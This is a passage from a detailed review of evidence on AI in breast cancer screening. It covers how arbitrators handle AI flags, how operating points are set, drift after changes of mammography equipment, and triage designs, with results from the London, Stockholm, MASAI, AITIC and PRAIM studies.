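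Other studies handled arbitration differently. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the Danish study, simulated an arbitrator with the same sensitivity and specificity as the real arbitrators. This lets AI add recalls, but it assumes that arbitrators would judge cases flagged only by the AI as accurately as they judged disagreements between two human readers. The Dutch study *AI as an independent second reader* (2025) left arbitration out and recalled every woman whom either the person or the AI flagged, which is roughly equivalent to having an arbitrator who accepts every flag. Sensitivity was 8.4 percentage points higher than with two people, and the recall rate rose from 2.9% to 5.0%.

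Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of AI as an independent reader and found almost the same detection rate as with two human readers (ratio 0.98). The pool includes Sharma's simulation, so some of that similarity may come from the simulation method. Studies in which people actually arbitrated, such as the London one and the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, are better evidence.

Reusing the second reader's opinion is reasonable for one workflow, in which the AI's result counts only when it matches the first reader's and a second person reads all the other cases. The old records then show what that person decided. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* simulated a "supporting" AI reader of this type on 306,839 examinations. Workload fell by 42.5%, and the detection rate was 8.0 per 1,000 compared with 8.1. In this workflow, however, AI cannot find a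 cancer that both people would have missed.

### Setting the operating point

A lower operating point makes the AI flag more cancers and more healthy women, and so sends more cases to arbitration. The Danish study ran one AI system on 257,671 mammograms in place of the first reader. On the system's scale from 0 to 10, the operating point was set at 9.57 to match the first reader's sensitivity and at 9.71 to match the first reader's specificity.

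| | Two people | AI matched on sensitivity | AI matched on specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the workflow | 73.9% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Specificity of the workflow | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Recall rate | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Arbitration rate | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

The workflow with the lower point found 33 more cancers than the one with the higher point, but it also led to roughly 1,700 more recalls. That is about 50 recalls for each additional cancer, whereas the workflow with the higher point recalled four or five women for each cancer it found. The screening programme has to decide whether the additional cancers found justify the additional recalls.

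The Danish researchers chose both points using data from the same women on whom they measured the results, which a live service cannot do. Kelly and colleagues used separate sets of earlier examinations from each service, and looked for the point that gave the highest sensitivity while keeping recalls and arbitrations within agreed limits. Sharma and colleagues used the manufacturer's setting at every site. In Hungary that setting gave Mia a specificity of 96.1%, about six points higher than at the British sites.

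### Drift after a change of equipment

Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system silently alongside two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, covering 12 sites and 9,266 examinations. The technical link worked, and the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the screen, while the first human reading came about two days later. But the national screening software could not import the AI's results automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI does not provide. Eight of the nine services the team interviewed still moved cases along on paper.

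The initial operating points came from data that was about eight years old, and at both services the AI recalled more than twice as many women as the first readers did. The team had planned to correct them after two weeks, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's and fewer than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations. With the new operating points, one service met the recall target and the other still missed it by more than three percentage points.

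Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the cause. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a recent Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The AI still ranked examinations well. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.98 per breast in both the older and the live data. Scores had risen for breasts with and without cancer, and changing the recall threshold can largely correct that.

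Adjusting the operating point cannot correct a loss of ranking ability. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested an AI system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With the same operating point for all three, the AI flagged 23.5% of examinations from the Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from the Philips machines, where its sensitivity was 66%. Setting a separate point for each type, ranging from 16 to 37 on a scale of 100, raised sensitivity on the Philips images to 77%. This was still the lowest of the three, though the estimate is rough because it is based on only 35 cancers. Blum and colleagues suggest that services may have to stop using AI on some machines. They also had to exclude one screening site because the software could not read images from its machine until late in the study.

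The Philips result shows a weakness in how services can monitor an AI reader. Kelly and colleagues had to use recall rates to adjust their operating points, because they could not yet know the sensitivity. A sudden rise in recalls is easy to notice, but a fall looks like a lighter workload, and it may be a long time before anyone connects it with missed cancers. The two London services found only 73 cancers between them during the live phase, too few to reveal a moderate loss of sensitivity.

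Average results from elsewhere are a poor guide to how an AI will perform on a particular service's machines. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues pooled 14 studies and found an average area under the curve of 0.89, but calculated that the figure in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. They recommend testing each system locally before use. The software also changes. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* (2023) describes a separate trial for every vendor and version as impractical and argues for rapid tests on stored NHS images instead.

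Recalibration does not always happen, even when it is planned. Before the Aberdeen study began, the manufacturer advised recalibrating, but time and governance constraints prevented it. The researchers instead used operating points from an earlier study at the same site. They also paused all changes to the mammography machines until the study ended, which a permanent screening service could not do for long.

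## What arbitrators do when AI and a reader disagree

When AI flags a cancer that the human reader passed as normal, the woman benefits only if the arbitrators recall her. Arbitrators have long settled disagreements between human readers, and their results in those cases are a baseline for judging how they handle disagreements with AI.

### Disagreements between two people

The Dublin panel of three to five radiologists, whose work Nuala Healy and colleagues reviewed, discussed about 2,500 women in five years. It recalled roughly 1,000 of them, of whom 108 had cancer. Eight of the women it did not recall later had an interval cancer, according to Health Imaging's *Getting more eyes on mammograms bolsters cancer care*. On those figures, the panel recalled 93% of the cancers on which its readers had disagreed and spared about 1,500 women a recall. The true percentage is probably lower because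 the centre's records of interval cancers were poor, as AuntMinnie reported.

Better records exist for Norway, where the consensus meeting recalled 697 women with cancer after the two radiologists disagreed. Martiniussen and colleagues also reported 97 interval cancers and 243 next-round cancers among the women the meeting dismissed after a disagreement. The meeting therefore recalled 88% of the discordant cancers if only interval cancers count as misses, and 67% if next-round cancers count too. The earlier worked example assumed 80%, which lies between the two. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible at the time, or arose in a different part of the breast from the one under discussion.

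Discordant cancers are harder to judge than most. In Norway, cancers that only one of two radiologists had flagged had a median diameter of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those that both had flagged. *Review of the characteristics of screen detected cancers following discordant recall* (Pillai, Khan and colleagues, 2021) classed 65 of 104 discordant cancers at an English service as small.

A flag also remains informative after arbitrators dismiss it. Among the Norwegian women dismissed at the consensus meeting, 3.9 per 1,000 had an interval cancer within two years, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both radiologists had passed.

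### Real arbitrators and 45,602 women

Warren and colleagues asked working arbitrators to make the decisions that researchers have to guess in simulations. They selected 25,000 women from each of two London centres, most of them screened in 2016. After excluding women whose examinations the AI could not read and 44 with unclear records, they analysed 45,602, of whom 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The original readers cast both votes in the human arm, and the AI's vote replaced the second reader's in the AI arm.

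The arbitrators were 22 readers from the same centres, only one of whom had used AI before. They worked in pairs and made 8,732 decisions. Each pair first looked at the new mammogram and any earlier one, then at the original human opinions and, in the AI arm, the AI's boxes. No patient's care depended on these decisions, which may have affected how carefully the arbitrators judged, but this was true of both arms.

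The table shows how many cancers at least one reader flagged and how many the workflow finally recalled. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | All cancers | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
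| Next-round cancers | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without. The confidence interval for this difference of 1.2 percentage points runs from −0.7 to 3.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a very small loss to a modest gain. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. The study's non-inferiority test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points on either measure. Both results were well within that margin, although it was generous, particularly for specificity.

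Before arbitration, the AI's advantage was in cancers that the service had missed at the time. The person and AI flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, more than twice as many as two people did. After arbitration, only 8.8% and 8.1% were recalled. In total, the person and AI flagged 73 more of these later cancers than two people did, but only 10 more were recalled. Arbitrators recalled 41% of the later cancers that two people had flagged and 25% of those that a person and AI had flagged. Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader had not led to earlier detection.

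The first row of the table favours the human arm. It includes only cancers found at the original screen, where people had to recall the woman for a cancer to be found, so the original readers flagged all 352 by definition. A cancer that only the AI could have found in 2016 appears in one of the lower rows.

That row also shows how much arbitration varies between occasions. In the human arm, the original votes stayed the same and only the arbitrators changed, yet the new pairs dismissed 26 cancers that the service had found and recalled 21 later cancers that it had missed. The two arms differ by nine cancers in total, which is small compared with that variation.

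### Why arbitrations more than doubled at one centre

The AI raised arbitrations by 142% at one London centre and by 22% at the other. It performed almost identically at both, so the difference must come from the rules and the human readers' habits.

At the first centre, a case goes to arbitration only if the two recall decisions differ. The published rates imply that the two human readers agreed on recalling roughly 750 women, whereas the first reader and the AI agreed on about 360. The first reader's flags are the same in both arms, so about 390 of the 1,267 additional arbitrations concerned women who would have gone straight to assessment if a second person had read their mammograms. The rest arose because, among women the first reader had not flagged, the AI flagged many more than the second reader did.

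Two human readers may also agree more often than a reader and the AI because the second reader can check the first one's opinion, as at the sites Sharma and colleagues studied, while the AI reads the images without seeing that opinion.

The second centre sends every flagged case to arbitration, whether or not the readers agree. The AI increases the number of arbitrations only by adding more flags than the person it replaced, who already flagged cases readily.

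The extra arbitrations at the first centre probably helped. Its recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, while the second centre's hardly changed (4.1% and 4.2%). The most likely explanation is that arbitrators could now decide against recalling some women who would previously have gone straight to assessment. If so, the first centre could have achieved part of this reduction without AI, by arbitrating every proposed recall.

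### The 93 cancers that arbitrators overruled

The arbitrators dismissed 93 women with cancer whom the AI had recommended for recall. The service had found 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Specialists outside the study had marked the true position of the cancer for 84 of the women, so Warren and colleagues could check the AI's boxes against these marks.

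- In 24 cases, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other area.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer, and it had marked one correctly and missed another.
- In 36, it had marked only the wrong place.

In the last group, 43% of the total, the arbitrators were right about the area they had been asked to judge. These cases count as AI successes only because the study counts recalls per woman. Some are chance results, because the AI drew at least one box on the images of 7% of healthy women. At that rate, it would flag about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if it had no ability to detect those cancers.

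Wrong marks are common with other systems too. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked 16 of 46 interval cancers correctly and 11 in the wrong place. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes ten interval cancers with a raised AI score in women who had previously had breast surgery or a biopsy. The software marked the cancer in three of these cases and a different area in the other seven.

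That leaves 48 London cases in which the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly. If the arbitrators had recalled all of those women, sensitivity would have been about 56% instead of 49%. Further tests might still not have confirmed every cancer, since some were at a very early stage.

The arbitrators were good at recognising cancers that people had already found, overruling the AI on only 13 of the roughly 330 it flagged. But they could barely distinguish women with later cancers from healthy women. They overruled the AI on 80 of the roughly 105 women it flagged who had interval or next-round cancers (76%), and on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it flagged (74%). Across these two groups, arbitration therefore reduced the number of flags without making the remaining ones much more likely to be correct.

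False boxes drawn by the AI may have contributed to arbitrators' decisions to overrule it. The overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for healthy women. An arbitrator who sees that one box is plainly wrong may give less weight to the others.

Earlier mammograms probably also influenced the arbitrators. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers but only about half of the AI arm's arbitrations overall. The arbitrators reported that these images changed their decision in about two-thirds of the overruled cases that had them. They knew that the AI did not use earlier images. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 called the AI unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 said that it flagged too many calcifications, which are small calcium deposits that are often harmless. Fifteen said they "somewhat trusted"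 the AI, the second-lowest of five options.

### The Stockholm trial

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The trial tested AI in live screening, so dismissing a flag had consequences for the woman. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every examination without knowing the others' opinions. The AI system came from Lunit, which helped fund the trial. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. They could see which of the three had flagged her, the AI's score and its outlines of suspicious areas.

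Because every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could calculate what different combinations of readers would have found in the same women.

| First-stage readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

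One radiologist with AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but after the discussions there were 4% fewer recalls and 11 more cancers were found (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). Karolinska Institutet (2023) announced that the hospital had used one radiologist with AI in routine screening since June 2023.

The trial did not reproduce that routine exactly. When only the AI had flagged a woman, the panel knew that two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, whereas in a service that has replaced one reader it would know of only one. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that this knowledge "nudged" the discussion towards dismissal, so that the trial underestimated how many cancers AI can help find. It may also have helped the panel reject false alarms, in which case a real service would recall more healthy women than the table suggests. The AI-only row has a similar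 weakness, because the panel could still draw on both radiologists' opinions.

The trial also could not measure sensitivity, because it counted only cancers that the programme found. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for interval cancers among the women the panel had decided not to recall.

In a second analysis, published in *Radiology* in 2025, the Stockholm group compared what happened to women according to who or what had flagged them. The first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The third is their product, the share of all flagged women in whom the screening programme found cancer.

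| Who flagged the woman | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancer found among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as one flagged only by the AI, although the AI-only group yielded twice as many cancers per flag. It also recalled a larger share of the women flagged by both radiologists without AI than of those flagged by AI and one radiologist, although the latter were about seven times as likely to have a cancer that the programme found. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports yields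 for invasive cancer alone of 13% after an AI flag and 3.07% after a flag from one radiologist, so detection of slow-growing, non-invasive disease does not explain the pattern.

### Did the panel recall too few women?

The 22% yield alone cannot show that the panel should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. It is an average over the women the panel did recall, presumably the most suspicious cases, and is little evidence about the women it dismissed.

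At the Stockholm rates, the panel would recall 46 of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI and find 10 cancers. If two of the other 954 women have a detectable cancer, recalling them all would mean 477 recalls for each extra cancer, and the panel was right to be strict. If 40 of them do, it would mean about 24 recalls for each extra cancer, and the panel missed most of the cancers in the group. The yield among the women recalled is 22% in both cases. The 2025 analysis allows for the first possibility, since it acknowledges, according to AuntMinnie, that the signs in these mammograms may be less obvious to a radiologist.

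A low yield is more informative. If a panel recalls the most suspicious women first, the last woman it recalls is less likely to have cancer than the average recalled woman. Only 3.4% of the women recalled after a flag from one radiologist had cancer, so some of them must have had an even lower chance of it. The Stockholm figures are therefore better evidence that the panel recalled too many women flagged by a radiologist than that it recalled too few flagged by AI.

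The London study comes closer to answering the question, because it followed the women whom arbitrators had dismissed. Arbitrators overruled 2,400 AI flags, of which 93 (3.9%) were for women with cancer and 2,307 were false alarms. Recalling all of these women would have meant about 26 recalls for each cancer, or about 50 if only correctly marked cancers count. The AI arm as a whole needed five. Recalling every woman the AI flags would therefore find too few cancers per recall by London standards, though 26 recalls per cancer is close to the yield that the Stockholm panel accepted when the flag came from a colleague. There is more to gain from helping arbitrators pick out the 48 correctly marked cases.

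### Designing the arbitration step

Existing research gives services little guidance on resolving these disagreements. In *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues searched through 601 publications, kept 26, and found too little evidence to say how best to resolve disagreements even between people. For disagreements with AI, most of the options below rest on one experiment or on indirect comparisons.

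**Hiding the source of a mark.** If arbitrators distrust AI, a service could show every mark in the same form and leave out its source. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists made the final decision after reviewing boxes drawn by a first reader, either AI or one of five other radiologists. They were told the first reader's identity in a random half of the cases.

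Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the first reader's identity and 13.6% when they did not. They were also about twice as likely to reach the right decision after an AI error as after an equivalent human one, mainly because they removed more of the AI's false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, and the published counts imply that all 13 came from the AI. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, more than a third of the women had cancer and a single second reader made the decision, so arbitrators in a live service may behave differently.

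The source of a flag is also useful information. In Stockholm, a flag from AI alone was twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a flag from one radiologist alone. Arbitrators who knew such figures for their own service could weigh each flag accordingly, but only if they could see its source. Warren and colleagues suggest that feedback on how the AI's predictions turned out may help arbitrators interpret them.

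To help arbitrators tell a borderline flag from a confident one, Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each box. The London pairs had no confidence values. The Stockholm panel had scores and outlines, and all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged were in the place it had marked. Selection partly explains this perfect record, because a cancer that the AI had marked in the wrong place was less likely to lead to a recall and so be counted.

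Arbitrators can also dismiss too many cases because the AI score is low. In the Stockholm trial, the panel recalled a woman whose score of 54 was barely above the operating point of 53.4 and whom neither radiologist had flagged. She had a 6 mm invasive cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who saw AI marks and scores on 758 examinations, half with cancer, had higher specificity (85%, up from 67%) but lower sensitivity (78%, down from 84%). Arbitrators could respond to a low score in the same way, although these radiologists were reading rather than arbitrating.

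Raising the operating point is another way to make flags more credible. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which the software's alert for suspicious examinations applied to only 1.5% of all examinations. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and 9% of those alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The rate is not directly comparable with Stockholm's 4.6%, because these alerts went to the person reading the examination. Still, people clearly act on AI flags when many of them are right. However, a higher operating point leaves out the fainter cancers that the London AI could flag.

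**Using earlier images.** Earlier mammograms help arbitrators dismiss areas that have not changed, but a slow-growing cancer can also look stable. This may be why so many of the 93 overruled cases had earlier images. Withholding these images would probably lead arbitrators to recall more healthy women. Warren and colleagues propose instead that the AI should analyse them too. Arbitrators would then have less reason to assume that the AI had flagged something only because it lacked the earlier images.

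**One arbitrator or several.** Garnett found cancer in 8.4% of the women recalled in Coventry, where a single third reader decided. The Dublin panel's figure was about 11%. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reported 40 cancers among 312 women recalled (13%) in a Northern Irish unit that used consensus meetings. The services differed in period, equipment and how often readers disagreed, so the higher yields may not be due to the extra people. London and Stockholm both used two arbitrators, and neither tested a different number.

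Who takes part in arbitration may matter as much as how many people do. In Germany, according to *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, both original readers discuss the case with a third physician. If AI replaces one of them and flags a woman whom the other passed, the only original reader in the discussion is the one who saw nothing wrong, and nobody present can explain why the AI flagged her. A screening service could reduce this imbalance by leaving the original reader out of such discussions, as often happened in Stockholm, where whoever was available arbitrated.

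Some cases may not need arbitration. Warren and colleagues mention sending women straight to assessment when the AI is highly confident. Women could also be recalled without arbitration when the AI and one radiologist both flag them. In Stockholm, 9.7% of the women flagged by that combination had a cancer that the programme found, even though the panel decided against recalling most of them. If all of them had been recalled, the share found to have cancer would have been at least as high as among Coventry's arbitrated recalls, but there would have been about 2.6 times as many recalls in that group.

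A service could also invite women back early when arbitrators have dismissed a flag but some doubt remains. Martiniussen and colleagues recommend such personalised follow-up because they found a higher cancer risk among women whose flags were dismissed. It would give a small cancer time to become visible without sending all these women for immediate tests. It would also need extra capacity. In London, an early repeat mammogram after every overruled AI flag would have meant an extra examination for about 5% of the women screened.

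## AI that decides how many people read an examination

Triage uses the AI score to decide how many people read an examination. In some versions people still make every recall decision, and in others the software makes some of them alone. When the AI's result instead counts as one of the readings, arbitrators have to settle its disagreements with human readers.

### Three versions of triage

The table follows examinations with low, middle and high scores through three designs.

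| AI score | Every examination read | Low scores unread | Only middle scores read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One person reads | Normal result, nobody reads | Normal result, nobody reads |
| Middle | One person reads | Two people read | People read |
| High | Two people read | Two people read | Automatic recall, nobody reads |

If one person reads each examination that the AI scores low, that reader can still find a cancer in it. If nobody reads these examinations, the cancer can't be found until the woman notices symptoms or attends her next screen. With automatic recall, every high-scoring cancer leads to further tests, but so do high-scoring harmless findings that a reader might have dismissed.

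### A randomised trial of single and double reading

In MASAI, a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden, at least one person read every examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with the AI system Transpara. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and the results for the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

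Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9. Two read each one scored 10, and the second could see the first one's opinion. The radiologists knew the score before they began. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks over suspicious areas, but were told to read the images unaided first.

The table covers the 39,996 women in the AI arm at that stage, except 306 whose examinations the software could not score.

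| Score | Examinations | Readers | AI information | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | Score | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Score and marks | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Score and marks | 208 | 72.3 |

The software labelled the top 1.2% of examinations, 490 in total, "extra high risk". The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 189. Of those, 136 had cancer, which was 56% of all the cancers found in the AI arm.

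*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added two years of follow-up, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each arm.

| | Double reading | Reading with AI |
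|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%. The result narrowly rules out an increase that large, but it does not establish that the rate fell.

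About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Women were randomly assigned to arms of almost equal size, yet by the end of follow-up 420 in the AI arm had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 355 in the other. Some of that difference may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers that ordinary screening would have left undiagnosed for the whole two years, and some of these may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm.

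The types of cancer found are mostly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and the rest were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The lowest grade of the main in situ type, which is the most likely to be harmless, was equally rare in both arms (three cases each). But the AI arm had 100 low-grade invasive cancers against 67 in the other arm, the largest increase of any invasive grade. Among the interval cancers, the AI arm had fewer that were larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive molecular types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these interval cancer comparisons as descriptive only.

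The 44.2% fall in workload is based on counting each consensus meeting as two readings. If a meeting took as long as five readings, as Kelly and colleagues assumed for an arbitration, the saving would still be about 42%. They estimated a 32% saving from replacing the second reader, although first-stage readings fell by about 46% in both studies. The difference comes from the meetings, which were similar in number with AI (2,023) and without (1,958) in MASAI because the AI had no vote and a high score that the readers judged harmless needed no further discussion.

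MASAI's radiologists all worked at one unit with unusually low recall rates, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Another service might not get the same result from single reading.

### Why MASAI cannot isolate the effect of triage

The AI arm of MASAI differed from ordinary double reading in several ways. Most examinations had one reader instead of two. The readers knew the AI's score, could see its marks on about a quarter of the examinations, and had an instruction about the highest scores. MASAI tested these changes together, so its results cannot show how much each one contributed.

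No group of women in the AI arm had more human readers than it would have had in the other arm, and removing a second reader does not by itself find cancers. Readers must therefore have found the 76 additional cancers because of what the AI showed them, or because they read differently once the software had sorted their work. Single reading may also have missed some cancers that a second reader would have found, in which case the AI's information helped readers find more than 76.

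The score serves as both a triage tool and a reading aid, as Lång and colleagues intended. They expected radiologists to recall women more readily if they knew that cancer was common in a worklist, and to raise fewer false alarms if they knew it was rare. The radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, and one in about 1,000 with lower scores.

A trial would need four arms to separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing readers the AI's scores and marks: ordinary double reading, double reading with AI marks, triage with the scores and marks hidden from readers, and triage with both visible. Each arm would need tens of thousands of women, because so few have cancer.

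Indirect evidence suggests that most of the increase in cancer detection came from the reading aid rather than from triage. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two people read every examination with AI support. On ordinary mammograms, the readers found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years, so detection rose without any triage. The recall rate also rose, from 6.2% to 6.6%. However, a comparison with earlier years is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of triage and found almost no change in detection (ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07). Their review includes retrospective studies in which people had already read the images without AI, so the result is consistent with triage alone adding little.

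The measured difference in detection between MASAI's two arms also grew during the trial. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher overall. Subtracting the early results from the final ones gives about 94 cancers among the last 13,000 women in the AI arm and about 59 among a similar number in the other arm. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the software and coming to trust it. But detection in the other arm fell over the same period, which learning to use AI would not explain, so part of the change is probably due to chance.

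### Leaving low scores unread

AITIC, a study in Córdoba, Spain, tested triage in which nobody reads examinations with low AI scores. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the study applied two strategies to the same women's examinations. In one, two people independently read every examination without AI. In the other, nobody read examinations with a Transpara score below 8, and two people read the rest with the software's help.

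Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results for 31,301 women in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, an increase of about 15% in each.

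MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* records the registered hypothesis that AI would more than halve the workload without worsening detection or recall. The workload and detection results support this. But the AI strategy also led to about 220 more recalls and found about 31 more cancers, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, which is similar to the ratio in the programme's ordinary screening.

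The additional recalls and cancers must come from the third of examinations that people read with AI support, because leaving an examination unread can only prevent a recall. AITIC therefore combines triage with a reading aid, as MASAI did. The effect of the aid seems to depend on the type of image. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, while both stayed stable with tomosynthesis. The workload fell by similar amounts, 62.1% and 65.5%.

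In AITIC, two people also read every examination without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone. A programme that adopted the AI strategy would lose that protection.

### What people find among the low scores

The immediate harm of leaving examinations unread is that screening misses the cancers people would have found in them. In MASAI, single readers found six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. Those six were 2.5% of the cancers found in the AI arm at that stage.

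A much larger German study gives a similar figure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, but people still read them all. They found 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged examinations, or about one in 5,800. These made up 1.6% of all the cancers that screening found.

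Radiologists who used the software spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal. At that speed, two readers would spend about 126 hours on tagged examinations for each of those 45 cancers. The readers also recalled 68 women for each of these cancers.

Leaving the examinations tagged normal unread would save only about 43% of reading time, although they made up 57% of examinations. Radiologists read them faster than the others, which took 67 seconds on average.

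The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7% above the control group's instead of 17.6%, and its recall rate would have been 15.0% below instead of 2.5%. By these figures, a programme that left tagged examinations unread would lose very few detections and spare many healthy women a recall, but it would also limit what better readers could find later.

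Both studies may underestimate the loss, because a low score or a normal tag can make people less attentive. In PRAIM, people found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged normal when at least one radiologist used the AI software, and 0.23 when neither did. Lower attention could explain the difference, but radiologists also chose their software case by case and may have moved odd-looking examinations to their usual program. Using the higher rate for planning is safer.

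Symptoms are another difficulty. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores below 10 were for symptoms the women had reported. A service that leaves examinations unread needs some other way to make sure a person follows up when a woman mentions a lump.

A higher cut-off means fewer readings but more missed cancers. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested an earlier AI system on 2,652 examinations, a quarter of them with cancer. Leaving examinations with scores of 1 and 2 unread would have avoided 17% of readings and missed 1% of the cancers. Extending this to scores up to 5 would have avoided 47% of readings and missed 7% of the cancers. In MASAI, scores up to 7 covered 76% of examinations and 2.5% of cancers, but the cancer percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable. MASAI's includes only cancers that people found at screening, whereas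 the earlier study's includes every cancer in the test set.

### An alert after the reader has decided

PRAIM's software also included a safety net for examinations with very high scores. Only after the radiologist had read such an examination and judged it normal did the software show an alert and mark the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to keep or change the decision. The table shows what happened to these examinations among the 260,739 women in the AI group.

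| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, after a radiologist judged the images normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group. The PRAIM researchers write that screening would have missed all 204 of these cancers without the alerts. That is probably an overestimate, because two radiologists read each examination and an alert shows only that one of them had judged it normal. The other might have flagged it anyway. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and the planned follow-up of two to three years should show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

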